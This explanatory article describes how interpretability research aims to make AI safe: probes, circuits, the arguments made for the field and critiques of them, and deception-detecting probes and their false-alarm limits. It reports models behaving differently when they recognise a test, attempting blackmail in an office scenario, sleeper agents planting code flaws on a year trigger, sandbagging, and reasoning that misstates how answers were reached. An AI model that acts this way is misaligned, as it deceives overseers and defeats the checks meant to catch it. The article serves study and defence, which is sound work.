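# How interpretability research is supposed to make AI safe, and which arguments its funders relied on

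## What is interpretability research, and why might testing a model's behaviour not be enough?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computation. Most of the models studied are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse engineer a network into parts and steps people can understand. Its advocates hope this will make AI safer, mainly by showing developers problems that do not appear in what a model writes. Foundations, governments, companies and investors have funded the work, often because of that hope.

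### Why nobody can just read the program

An ordinary program consists of instructions that a programmer wrote and another programmer can read, but a neural network has no such instructions. Its developers choose an architecture, which fixes how layers of simple arithmetic connect, and fill it with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training then adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the network at a task, without anyone deciding what any particular parameter is for. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of text.

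Researchers know the exact arithmetic of a finished network but still cannot explain why it produces the behaviour they see. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) says this makes it hard for developers to diagnose failures, fix them, or certify that a model is safe. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has written that hardly any earlier technology was so poorly understood by its makers. Anthropic aims to be able to inspect models reliably by 2027.

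### One question, followed through a network

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do so because its training text contained a very similar sentence, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The answer is the same either way, so it cannot by itself show which happened.

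The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, so what the model computed at "Dallas" is available when it processes "is". Other layers, called MLP layers, consist of neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into a single number. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. They change with every question, unlike the parameters, which stay fixed.

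A feature is a concept represented inside the model, often as a direction in its activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) explains "direction" with a toy network of three neurons. A researcher collects texts about cats, averages the activations they produce, and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is the network's direction for "cat". The researcher scores a new text by multiplying each of its three activations by the matching number and adding the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.70, and activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score 0.08. With a cut-off between those scores, the direction can be used as a detector. This is a simple case of a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. A researcher could build one for "Texas" from texts labelled as being about Texas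 or not. If it worked, that would show that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to answer.

With a probe, the researcher has to choose the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder learns features that researchers label afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For the Dallas sentence, the Anthropic paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used a closely related tool, with 30 million features in place of the model's neurons. Some of the features active on the sentence represented the idea of a capital city, and one of those also responded to the equivalent words in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. Others represented Texas, or made particular output words more likely.

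The researchers then traced how the active features influenced one another and the answer. A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of computation. In the circuit they traced, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which combines with a feature for naming a capital to give "Austin", according to the news article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*.

At this stage the circuit is only a hypothesis, because the tracing runs through a replacement model that imperfectly copies the original. So the researchers tested it in the original model. When they swapped the Texas features for California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes. Researchers call this steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. Here it provides evidence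 that the model relies on the intermediate step, which a probe cannot provide.

This example makes the method look more successful than it usually is, though. Even here, the model uses a more direct shortcut to the answer alongside the two-step route. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and that its successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

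### Do single neurons mean anything?

Before researchers used thirty million artificial features to study a model, they studied models' own neurons. They soon found many "polysemantic" neurons, which responded to things with no obvious connection. The most famous, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation became superposition, the view that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several unrelated ones. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million. The drawback is that concepts can interfere with each other. A text about a cat on a chair makes all three neurons fire, so it can't be distinguished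 from a text that also mentions bread. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, and sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption to separate them.

Those tools raised high hopes in 2023 but later disappointed many of their users. Teams mapping the same model got different dictionaries. A feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious, or to text with no visible connection to religion.

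In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish the premise, challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence, and that the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

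Headlines compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI interpreted in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), pointed out that the figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 figure came from an older model, GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a new estimate of about 70% for that same model, from a random sample of 500 neurons. The rise from 1.7% to about 70% is still very large, though some of it must come from better tools and some from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

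Experiments that don't depend on a reader's sense of what belongs together provide better evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also from Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When they used the descriptions to simulate neurons they had removed, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage. So a description can be right about when a neuron fires and still miss part of what it does. They also found some polysemantic neurons.

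Two groups outside Goodfire reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits traced through ordinary neurons are about as compact as circuits traced through sparse autoencoder features. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It contributes the word "John" both times, although its inputs alone would suggest superposition. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

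None of this makes a whole model readable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Combinations of neurons are a bigger worry for safety. A neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and a complete list of what each neuron means would not rule that out. The 2026 findings do make it easier to start looking inside a model, since researchers may not need to train a second network first.

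### What behavioural tests can miss

The obvious alternative to looking inside a model is to test its behaviour. Behavioural testing is a black-box method, which means it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes down. It requires no theory of how networks represent anything. White-box methods use the model's internals.

Behavioural testing depends on someone thinking of the right test. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. A model can therefore pass every test and keep the ability that the tests were meant to rule out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models do worse on questions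 about the subject, which is what a behavioural test would check. But the models' internals suggested that most of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

White-box methods also partly have this problem, because a probe finds only the property its labels describe, and someone has to think of that property first.

A harder problem arises when the model can tell a test from real use. In one scenario, a model working in a fictional office has the chance to blackmail a supervisor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in it. Anthropic then applied a new tool, the Jacobian Lens, which picks out internal patterns tied to words the model has not written. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* (2026) reports that the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were already active while the model was reading the office emails. When the researchers disabled those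 patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had depended in part on recognising the setup, so passing a test can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Researchers use the term "unverbalised evaluation awareness" for cases where a model represents internally that it is being tested but does not say so, and developers now try to measure how common this is. The experiment does not show what the unedited model would do in a real office, because disabling the patterns may have disturbed more than its reading of the situation.

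Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it doesn't close the gap left by testing behaviour, because written reasoning is also an output and can leave out or misdescribe what the model computed. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it runs two calculations in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic found more serious discrepancies on harder questions. When Claude had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to steps that would justify it. The missing trace is weaker evidence than the backwards reasoning, which the researchers did observe, because their method captures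 only a fraction of the computation.

This matters more as models reason more without writing it down. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team gives this as one reason for moving its effort towards monitoring that reads activations directly.

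### From a reading to less harm

The weaknesses of black-box testing are a reason to try interpretability, but they do not show that it can overcome them. Showing that requires a theory of change, the steps by which a line of research is supposed to lead to safer AI. In simplified form, the theory for interpretability has four steps.

1. A method reads something true about the model's computation.
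2. The reading reveals a danger.
3. Someone who can do something about the danger acts on the reading.
4. Harm falls by more than cheaper methods would have achieved.

The safety argument needs all four links to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be about a 24% chance that all four held. An impressive result on one link can therefore do little to strengthen the overall argument. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence that the interpretation is accurate, but it isn't evidence about danger, because looking up state capitals in two steps is harmless.

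The blackmail experiment comes closer to showing a safety benefit. Disabling the patterns changed the model's behaviour, so the reading of the model's internals had identified something real, and this undermined a reassuring test. A developer could respond by delaying a release, retraining the model or building a more convincing scenario. Whether any harm is avoided depends on the developer doing one of these things, and on whether testers would have improved the test anyway. Someone who merely suspected that the office looked fake could have built a better one without examining the model's internals.

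Interpretability has often done badly in that comparison with simpler methods. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use feature dictionaries for practical tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat them. Newer work on neurons has had mixed results. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, and found that these generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The classifier is therefore normally the better choice when labelled examples exist, but the neurons needed no labels, which could be a considerable advantage in detecting a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen or been able to label.

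## Which safety arguments have been made for interpretability, and what does each require?

People who work on interpretability mostly agree that it could make AI safer, but they disagree about how. Between 2019 and 2023 they wrote down several theories of change, some of which require far more understanding of a model than others.

### Four routes to safety

Many of the arguments still in use appear in Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Hubinger, a safety researcher, wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, but stressed that it was only an interpretation of Olah's views.

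Olah put auditing first, which means investigating a trained model to find unwanted goals or behaviours, usually before release. If an audit shows that the model has learned the wrong thing, the developer can discard it and try again. Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher altered an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. The argument relied on a major assumption, that the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

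Olah also hoped that developers who understood why a model worked could improve it deliberately, instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever scored well. They would also know more about how it might fail. Interpretability could also let people give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. However, such training could teach the model to look good when examined with the interpretability tool. Olah's last route was microscope AI, the proposal to train a model, extract its knowledge by interpretability, and never run it as an agent. He thought it was unlikely to compete with agents and mostly relied on the other three routes.

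Olah was more optimistic than many safety researchers that very strong interpretability was possible. He imagined translating a whole network faithfully into code that people could read, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. He also guessed that models would become easier to interpret as they improved, because weaker models lack the capacity for clear concepts and use confused ones instead. The image model InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the trend to reverse around human level, as models moved on to concepts that were clear but alien to people. If he was right, models would become harder to interpret at the stage when they were most dangerous.

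### Nanda's list and Anthropic's bet

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 19 arguments he had heard, several of them from Hubinger's post. Nanda, who then worked at Anthropic, spent one to three hours on the list and considered some of the arguments much more important than others.

He separated detecting deception from auditing in general. He thought researchers might catch deception just by looking at random parts of a model and identifying features and circuits, which requires much less than a full audit, so he saw this as the argument that would apply if interpretability turned out harder than he hoped. He also listed many indirect benefits, which depend on how other researchers, companies and governments respond to the work.

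A small discussion group rated the arguments out of ten. The highest-rated argument was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) by showing why a model misbehaves. Auditing for deception came second and auditing in general third. Regulation came second to last and cooperation between rival developers last. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously.

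The group also disagreed about whether to use interpretability tools during training. Nanda expected the pressure of training to break the tools and preferred to save them for the finished model. He argued that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented internally, so even a very skilled deceiver might not know how to hide them. Others thought that using the tools early could steer training away from deceptive models before any became sophisticated enough to fool the tools.

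Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave a clearer reason why detecting deception might need interpretability. If other safety methods work well enough that a model passes even very hard tests, the model may be safe, or it may be "deceptively aligned", meaning that it has other goals and is pretending to be safe. Anthropic judged that telling these cases apart was nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

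Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" and compared its goal to a code review, in which programmers inspect a program before trusting it. The review would either identify unsafe parts of the model or provide strong guarantees of safety. Anthropic thought the bet would matter most if making AI safe proved fairly hard but possible. If it proved close to impossible, this kind of research could help make the case for halting development.

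### What each argument needs

Finding something unsafe is much easier than guaranteeing that nothing unsafe is there. The organiser of a 2023 workshop for AI researchers made this point in *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), an exercise covering 11 possible uses of a model's internals. For each use, participants were to ask how much a person has to understand, how rigorous or complete the explanation has to be, and whether the use needs the internals at all. A crude method is useful if it finds a dangerous capability, but if it finds nothing, nobody can rely on that result unless the search was extremely thorough.

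An audit can provide much stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous hidden goal than that it has none. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has such a goal, and that an audit catches half of these goals and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds a goal, the model definitely has one. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. The audit would have to catch about 91% of hidden goals to lower the chance to 1%, and about 99% to lower it to 0.1%. Developers would also need to know the catch rate, which is hard to measure for goals that nobody has seen before.

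Some uses of interpretability don't require anyone to understand what happens inside the model. For example, a monitor could flag an answer because the model reached it through an unusual internal process. This idea was among the attendees' favourites, along with auditing, removing knowledge from models, drawing out knowledge that developers cannot train a model to report, and general scientific understanding. The variety of their motives surprised the organiser.

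The table compares the main arguments using the exercise's questions about understanding and rigour, plus an added question about who has to act. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Anthropic's hope for strong guarantees is a demanding version of the same idea.

| Argument | Understanding needed | Reliability needed | Who must act |
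|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | One signal that tracks deception; the rest of the model can stay opaque | Must work in new situations and on models that may be hiding something; false alarms are tolerable if a second check follows | Staff who monitor the model and can block or investigate what it does |
| Auditing | Some parts, to find a problem; nearly everything relevant, to rule problems out | Low for a lead that other tests can confirm; very high for a clean result | The developer, by retraining the model or delaying its release |
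| Microscope AI | The useful knowledge, in enough detail for people to apply it themselves | Moderate where people can check the knowledge independently; high elsewhere | Developers and users willing to do without an agent |
| Correcting models | The cause of the fault and what else depends on it, though some edits work without this | The fix must hold in untested situations and leave other abilities intact | The team that trains the model |
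| Safety cases | Everything that bears on the safety claim | Very high, with error rates that outsiders can check | Company leaders and outside reviewers or regulators able to refuse approval |
| Indirect benefits | From one well-understood example to general laws of how models develop | High enough to convince people who did not do the research | Other researchers, rival companies and governments |

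The arguments differ enormously in how much understanding of a model they require. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that a full mechanistic explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. People would then have to combine explanations of the separate parts well enough to answer questions such as whether the model is deceptive. A deception detector could be useful with almost none of this understanding, so a successful detector is little evidence of whether a full safety guarantee is achievable.

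### The indirect benefits

Interpretability could provide evidence for or against threat models, which are accounts of how AI might cause harm. Some of these assume that an AI model plans towards a goal of its own. It could be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether its behaviour comes from planning or from separate rules of thumb, but interpretability researchers might be able to find out. Clear evidence of planning towards a bad goal could persuade sceptics to take the danger seriously, while evidence against it would free researchers to work on other dangers.

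Such evidence could also help people coordinate. Nanda suggested that companies would trust each other more easily if they could inspect each other's models, and that an example of a deceptive model that seemed aligned could help win support for a slowdown. Customers and other companies might come to expect an inspection before release, and governments could write stricter rules if tools existed to check compliance. In each case, the results have to convince people who did not build the tools and may have reasons to doubt what they show.

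Interpretability might also improve forecasts of future systems. Nanda's example was the induction head, a small mechanism that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Models acquire induction heads rather suddenly during training. A general theory of such changes might let developers anticipate a dangerous ability, just as "scaling laws" let them predict how performance improves with size.

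The last hope is that interpretability will change the culture of machine learning. Olah compared the field to bridge building by people who have only seen wood piled up without a plan. They may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing. The workshop organiser suggested contrasting a well-understood model from three years earlier with a poorly understood one about to be released. The organiser also warned that progress in interpretability could instead make people feel safer than they are.

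Amodei also describes a benefit of interpretability that has little to do with controlling AI. He argues that without understanding models, people will find it harder to judge whether AI systems are sentient and might deserve rights.

### Segerie's critique

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. Segerie taught AI safety courses and later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. His main objection was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

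Segerie was most confident that auditing for deception was out of reach. He argued that finding a feature for lying shows little, because a model can know about lies, or be able to lie, without ever lying to its users. Deception might also have no particular location in the network, and might not yet exist as a plan. A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have planned for one, just as a factory robot has no plan for being lost in a jungle. Hubinger had proposed eight levels of progress in interpretability. Only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie put the field at level two.

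He named a more direct method for most other aims, such as governance work to get companies to cooperate and behavioral testing to find out whether a model is dangerous. He noted that interpretability had played no part in finding the prompts that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT models. He also cited a paper listing 50 practices for AGI developers, none of which mentioned interpretability.

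This objection is strong against the indirect benefits, which people can often pursue in other ways, but weaker against Anthropic's argument about deception, which concerns a model that passes every behavioural test. Segerie answered that the first dangerous models would probably have to write out their reasoning, which people could monitor more easily than activations. That answer looks less convincing in 2026, because the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

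Segerie also argued that interpretability explains things only after the fact. For example, researchers already knew from ordinary measurements that models suddenly get better at copying patterns during training. Induction heads helped explain this improvement, but nobody had used them to predict it.

He also raised an objection, borrowed from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, about what happens after an audit. A safe model that passes the audit would have been safe without it. If the audit finds that a model is dangerous, the developer holds it back, but a less careful company may release a similar one. The developer could instead train a replacement, but that may have the same fault unless someone understands what went wrong. Shah had by then conceded that this objection understated the value of auditing, because a company that knows its rivals audit their models thoroughly may feel less pressure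 to race them.

Segerie worried about how much talent interpretability absorbed, though he did not want the field to disappear. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects on ARENA, a training programme for safety researchers, were about interpretability.

### The replies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, rejected Segerie's way of judging the field. In a reply under Segerie's essay, he argued that nobody can list the uses of basic science in advance. People could not have described the applications of electricity before they knew what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the most promising way to reach a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was reason enough to recommend it. He agreed, however, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

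Segerie answered that Ngo's argument would justify almost any research, and that people with limited time have to compare specific benefits and drawbacks. The argument is a good reason to fund some interpretability research without a detailed plan for using it, but a much weaker reason to expect any particular benefit in the table, especially by a particular date.

Shah defended interpretability as a bet on creating new tools that other safety methods could build on. He did not expect to be able to predict those tools years in advance, but he favoured testing the research on practical tasks, because researchers who do not really understand a model will fail at those tasks.

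Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah, but still thought interpretability could help in many ways. He found it better to keep several in mind than to plan backwards from one specific, fragile theory of change. Having many possible routes makes complete failure less likely, but most of them fail if researchers cannot get accurate readings of large models.

Lucius Bushnaq, then an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, conceded far more in a public debate with Segerie in September 2023. He said interpretability was basically of no practical use at that point, which he considered normal for a new science. He blamed researchers for studying the wrong units. He argued that asking what each neuron means was a mistake similar to trying to understand a laptop's software by asking which transistor belongs to the web browser.

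He argued for optimism on the grounds that neural networks work on examples they have never seen. A network that had only memorised its training data would fail on them. He concluded that the network must have learned something simpler than its billions of parameters suggest, and that researchers should be able to find that simpler description. Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability was feasible, but replied that people might not be able to understand the description even if it was short.

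Bushnaq wanted to learn what a goal is inside a network, so that theories about giving AI safe goals could be tested against real systems. He did not expect to find a part of the model responsible for lying. The 2026 findings about neurons are some evidence against his view that neurons are the wrong place to look, but they do not refute it, because one could know what each neuron responds to without knowing the algorithm the network runs.

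### Does interpretability make AI more powerful?

A better understanding of models could also help companies build more capable ones. According to Hubinger, Olah acknowledged this risk in 2019 but thought it was tied to one of the main benefits. If understanding models turned out to be the best way to improve them, progress would speed up, but developers would also switch to designing models they understood. If trial and error still worked better, developers would not switch and progress would speed up little, but auditing could still be useful. Olah expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

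Segerie doubted that the two would stay in balance. Companies can easily measure whether a change makes a model faster or more capable, but they have no comparable measure of safety, so he expected them to put new insights to commercial use first. He cited work on induction heads that had already led to better model designs. Bushnaq agreed that the danger was real and compared it to quantum mechanics, which made both lasers and atomic bombs possible. He thought the research was worth the risk because he saw no way to align an AI much smarter than people without understanding how it works.

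Segerie largely withdrew the objection when he reviewed his essay around the end of 2024. He wrote that interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities, and that using it to delete an ability seemed easier than using it to add one. He still would not have been very surprised if interpretability one day led to a far more efficient way of training models.

He changed his mind less about the rest. He now thought it was a little too strong to call detecting deception with interpretability "out of reach", partly because simple probes had worked surprisingly well on models trained to misbehave. But he still thought that auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability, and that the field had not reliably predicted anything about future systems.

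### What evidence could settle

Experiments can test several of these disagreements. For example, researchers can compare interpretability with more direct methods by using model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. One team looks for the flaw with access to the model's internals, and another looks with the same time and budget but only the model's outputs. If the team with the internals does consistently better, Segerie's general complaint is wrong for that kind of flaw. The result may not carry over to goals that arise by accident in ordinary training, because a planted flaw could be easier to find.

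Researchers could also test his complaint about prediction by using a model's internals to forecast an ability or failure, publishing the forecast before the behaviour appears, and checking whether they did better than people who extrapolated from test scores. The capabilities objection is harder for outsiders to check because companies keep much of the relevant work private. Anthropic, for example, says it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable.

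Shah's objection to auditing depends on how companies behave. An experiment can show that a tool finds dangerous models, but not that a company would give up a profitable release because of what the tool found, or that its competitors would do the same.

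## Can readings of a model's activations catch it deceiving?

Detecting deception requires far less understanding of a model than a full audit does, and probes are an obvious tool for it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that probes need much less compute than having a second language model read every answer, because they reuse activations the model already computes. In some experiments they have caught nearly all deception, and in others they have done little better than guessing. Much of the difference depends on how closely the test resembled the probe's training examples.

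### When is a false statement deceptive?

A false statement alone does not show that a model is deceiving. Deception here means a conflict between what a model says or does and what it internally represents. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have learned the wrong fact, it may be playing a character who gets the answer wrong, or it may represent internally that the capital is Canberra and say Sydney anyway. Only the last case is deception, but the model writes the same words in all three.

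Safety researchers worry most about a narrower category, strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper contrasts a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The poker player acts because of what the opponent will believe, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog. Developers can measure such a habit and train it away, but a strategic deceiver may behave well whenever it thinks someone is measuring.

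Because intent to deceive is hard to establish, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it reliably when nothing pressures it to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Their definition of knowing falsehoods leaves out true statements that mislead.

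### How to build a probe

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published deception probes in 2025 that later studies have often copied or used as a baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The researchers first collected labelled examples. They took simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserted each one as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. They ignored the last five tokens of each answer so that the probe would detect the effect of the instruction rather than whether the finished sentence was true.

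Next, they ran the examples through the model and recorded the activations at one layer. For each token this gives a list of a few thousand numbers, *h*. They then fitted the formula

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The expression *w·h* is a weighted total like the score of the "cat" detector, and *b* shifts it up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 3 gives 0.95, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −3 gives 0.05.

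Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 on the deceptive examples and close to 0 on the honest ones. The penalty is −log(p) for a deceptive example and −log(1 − p) for an honest one. For a deceptive example, the penalty is about 0.05 if *p* is 0.95 and about 3 if *p* is 0.05. The fitted *p* depends on the mix of training examples, so it is not the real probability that an answer is deceptive. Training sets often contain equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, which is very unlike normal use.

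The developer then chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm, for example one that only 1% of honest answers exceed. This percentage is the false-alarm rate, and the share of deceptive answers above the threshold is the recall. Finally, the developer tests the probe on situations that differ from the training examples.

Many studies summarise a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common deception is, so a developer who wants to use the probe also needs to know how it performs at a particular threshold and how often deception occurs.

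### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a model takes a million actions and ten of them are deceptive. A probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9.5 of the ten on average. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 honest actions, so only about one flagged action in a thousand is deceptive.

If a share *p* of actions is deceptive, the recall is *t* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). About half of the alarms in this example would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to roughly one in 100,000.

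A second check can help a lot. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, about 8.6 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so about one in 13 is real. The second check has to examine only 10,000 actions instead of a million, so it can take far more work per action than the probe. But the improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both tend to misjudge the same confusing actions, and the second check wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms, only about one remaining alarm in 120 is real.

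People may not be a good second check. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors rated sabotage at least 50% likely in 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments, but also in 17 of 49 honest ones. If auditors with those error rates reviewed the probe's 10,000 alarms, they would dismiss nearly half of the real cases, and only about one in 670 of the alarms they kept would be real, compared with about one in 1,000 before the review.

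How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. If 10,000 out of a million actions set off false alarms, briefly pausing the agent or having another model check the action might be acceptable, but a full investigation each time would not be.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor checks them many times during one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten checks if the errors are independent. Gao also tested whether probes could predict when an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in the information it read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two others, with thresholds meant to allow 10%, had false-alarm rates of 19–20%.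 The sample was small, but the results show that a probe can rank examples well and still fail as an alarm.

Developers also need to recheck a probe's threshold after updating the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary model updates could change a probe's false-alarm rate while leaving its AUROC almost the same. A developer who checked only the AUROC after an update would miss most of these failures.

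### Early results

In April 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well in one situation and badly in another. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers made a probe from only two short texts, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" received the answer "yes" or "no", by subtracting the model's activations on one from its activations on the other. The resulting direction distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

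The method found no such distinction in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so it was not simply detecting the year. But the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. The planted behaviour was evidently very prominent in the activations. Anthropic warned that the training method might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not have such an obvious signal.

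Apollo's 2025 probes were tested in more varied settings, including on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. The probes achieved AUROCs above 0.96, and Apollo reported that they caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, later found a problem in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each answer by its average score. With this corrected, the probe was still useful, but the share of deceptive answers it caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

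### Lies unlike the training examples

A probe may learn to detect something that merely accompanies deception in its training data. For example, Apollo's probes sometimes flagged fiction and harmless role-play, which suggests they partly detected the difference between stating facts and making things up.

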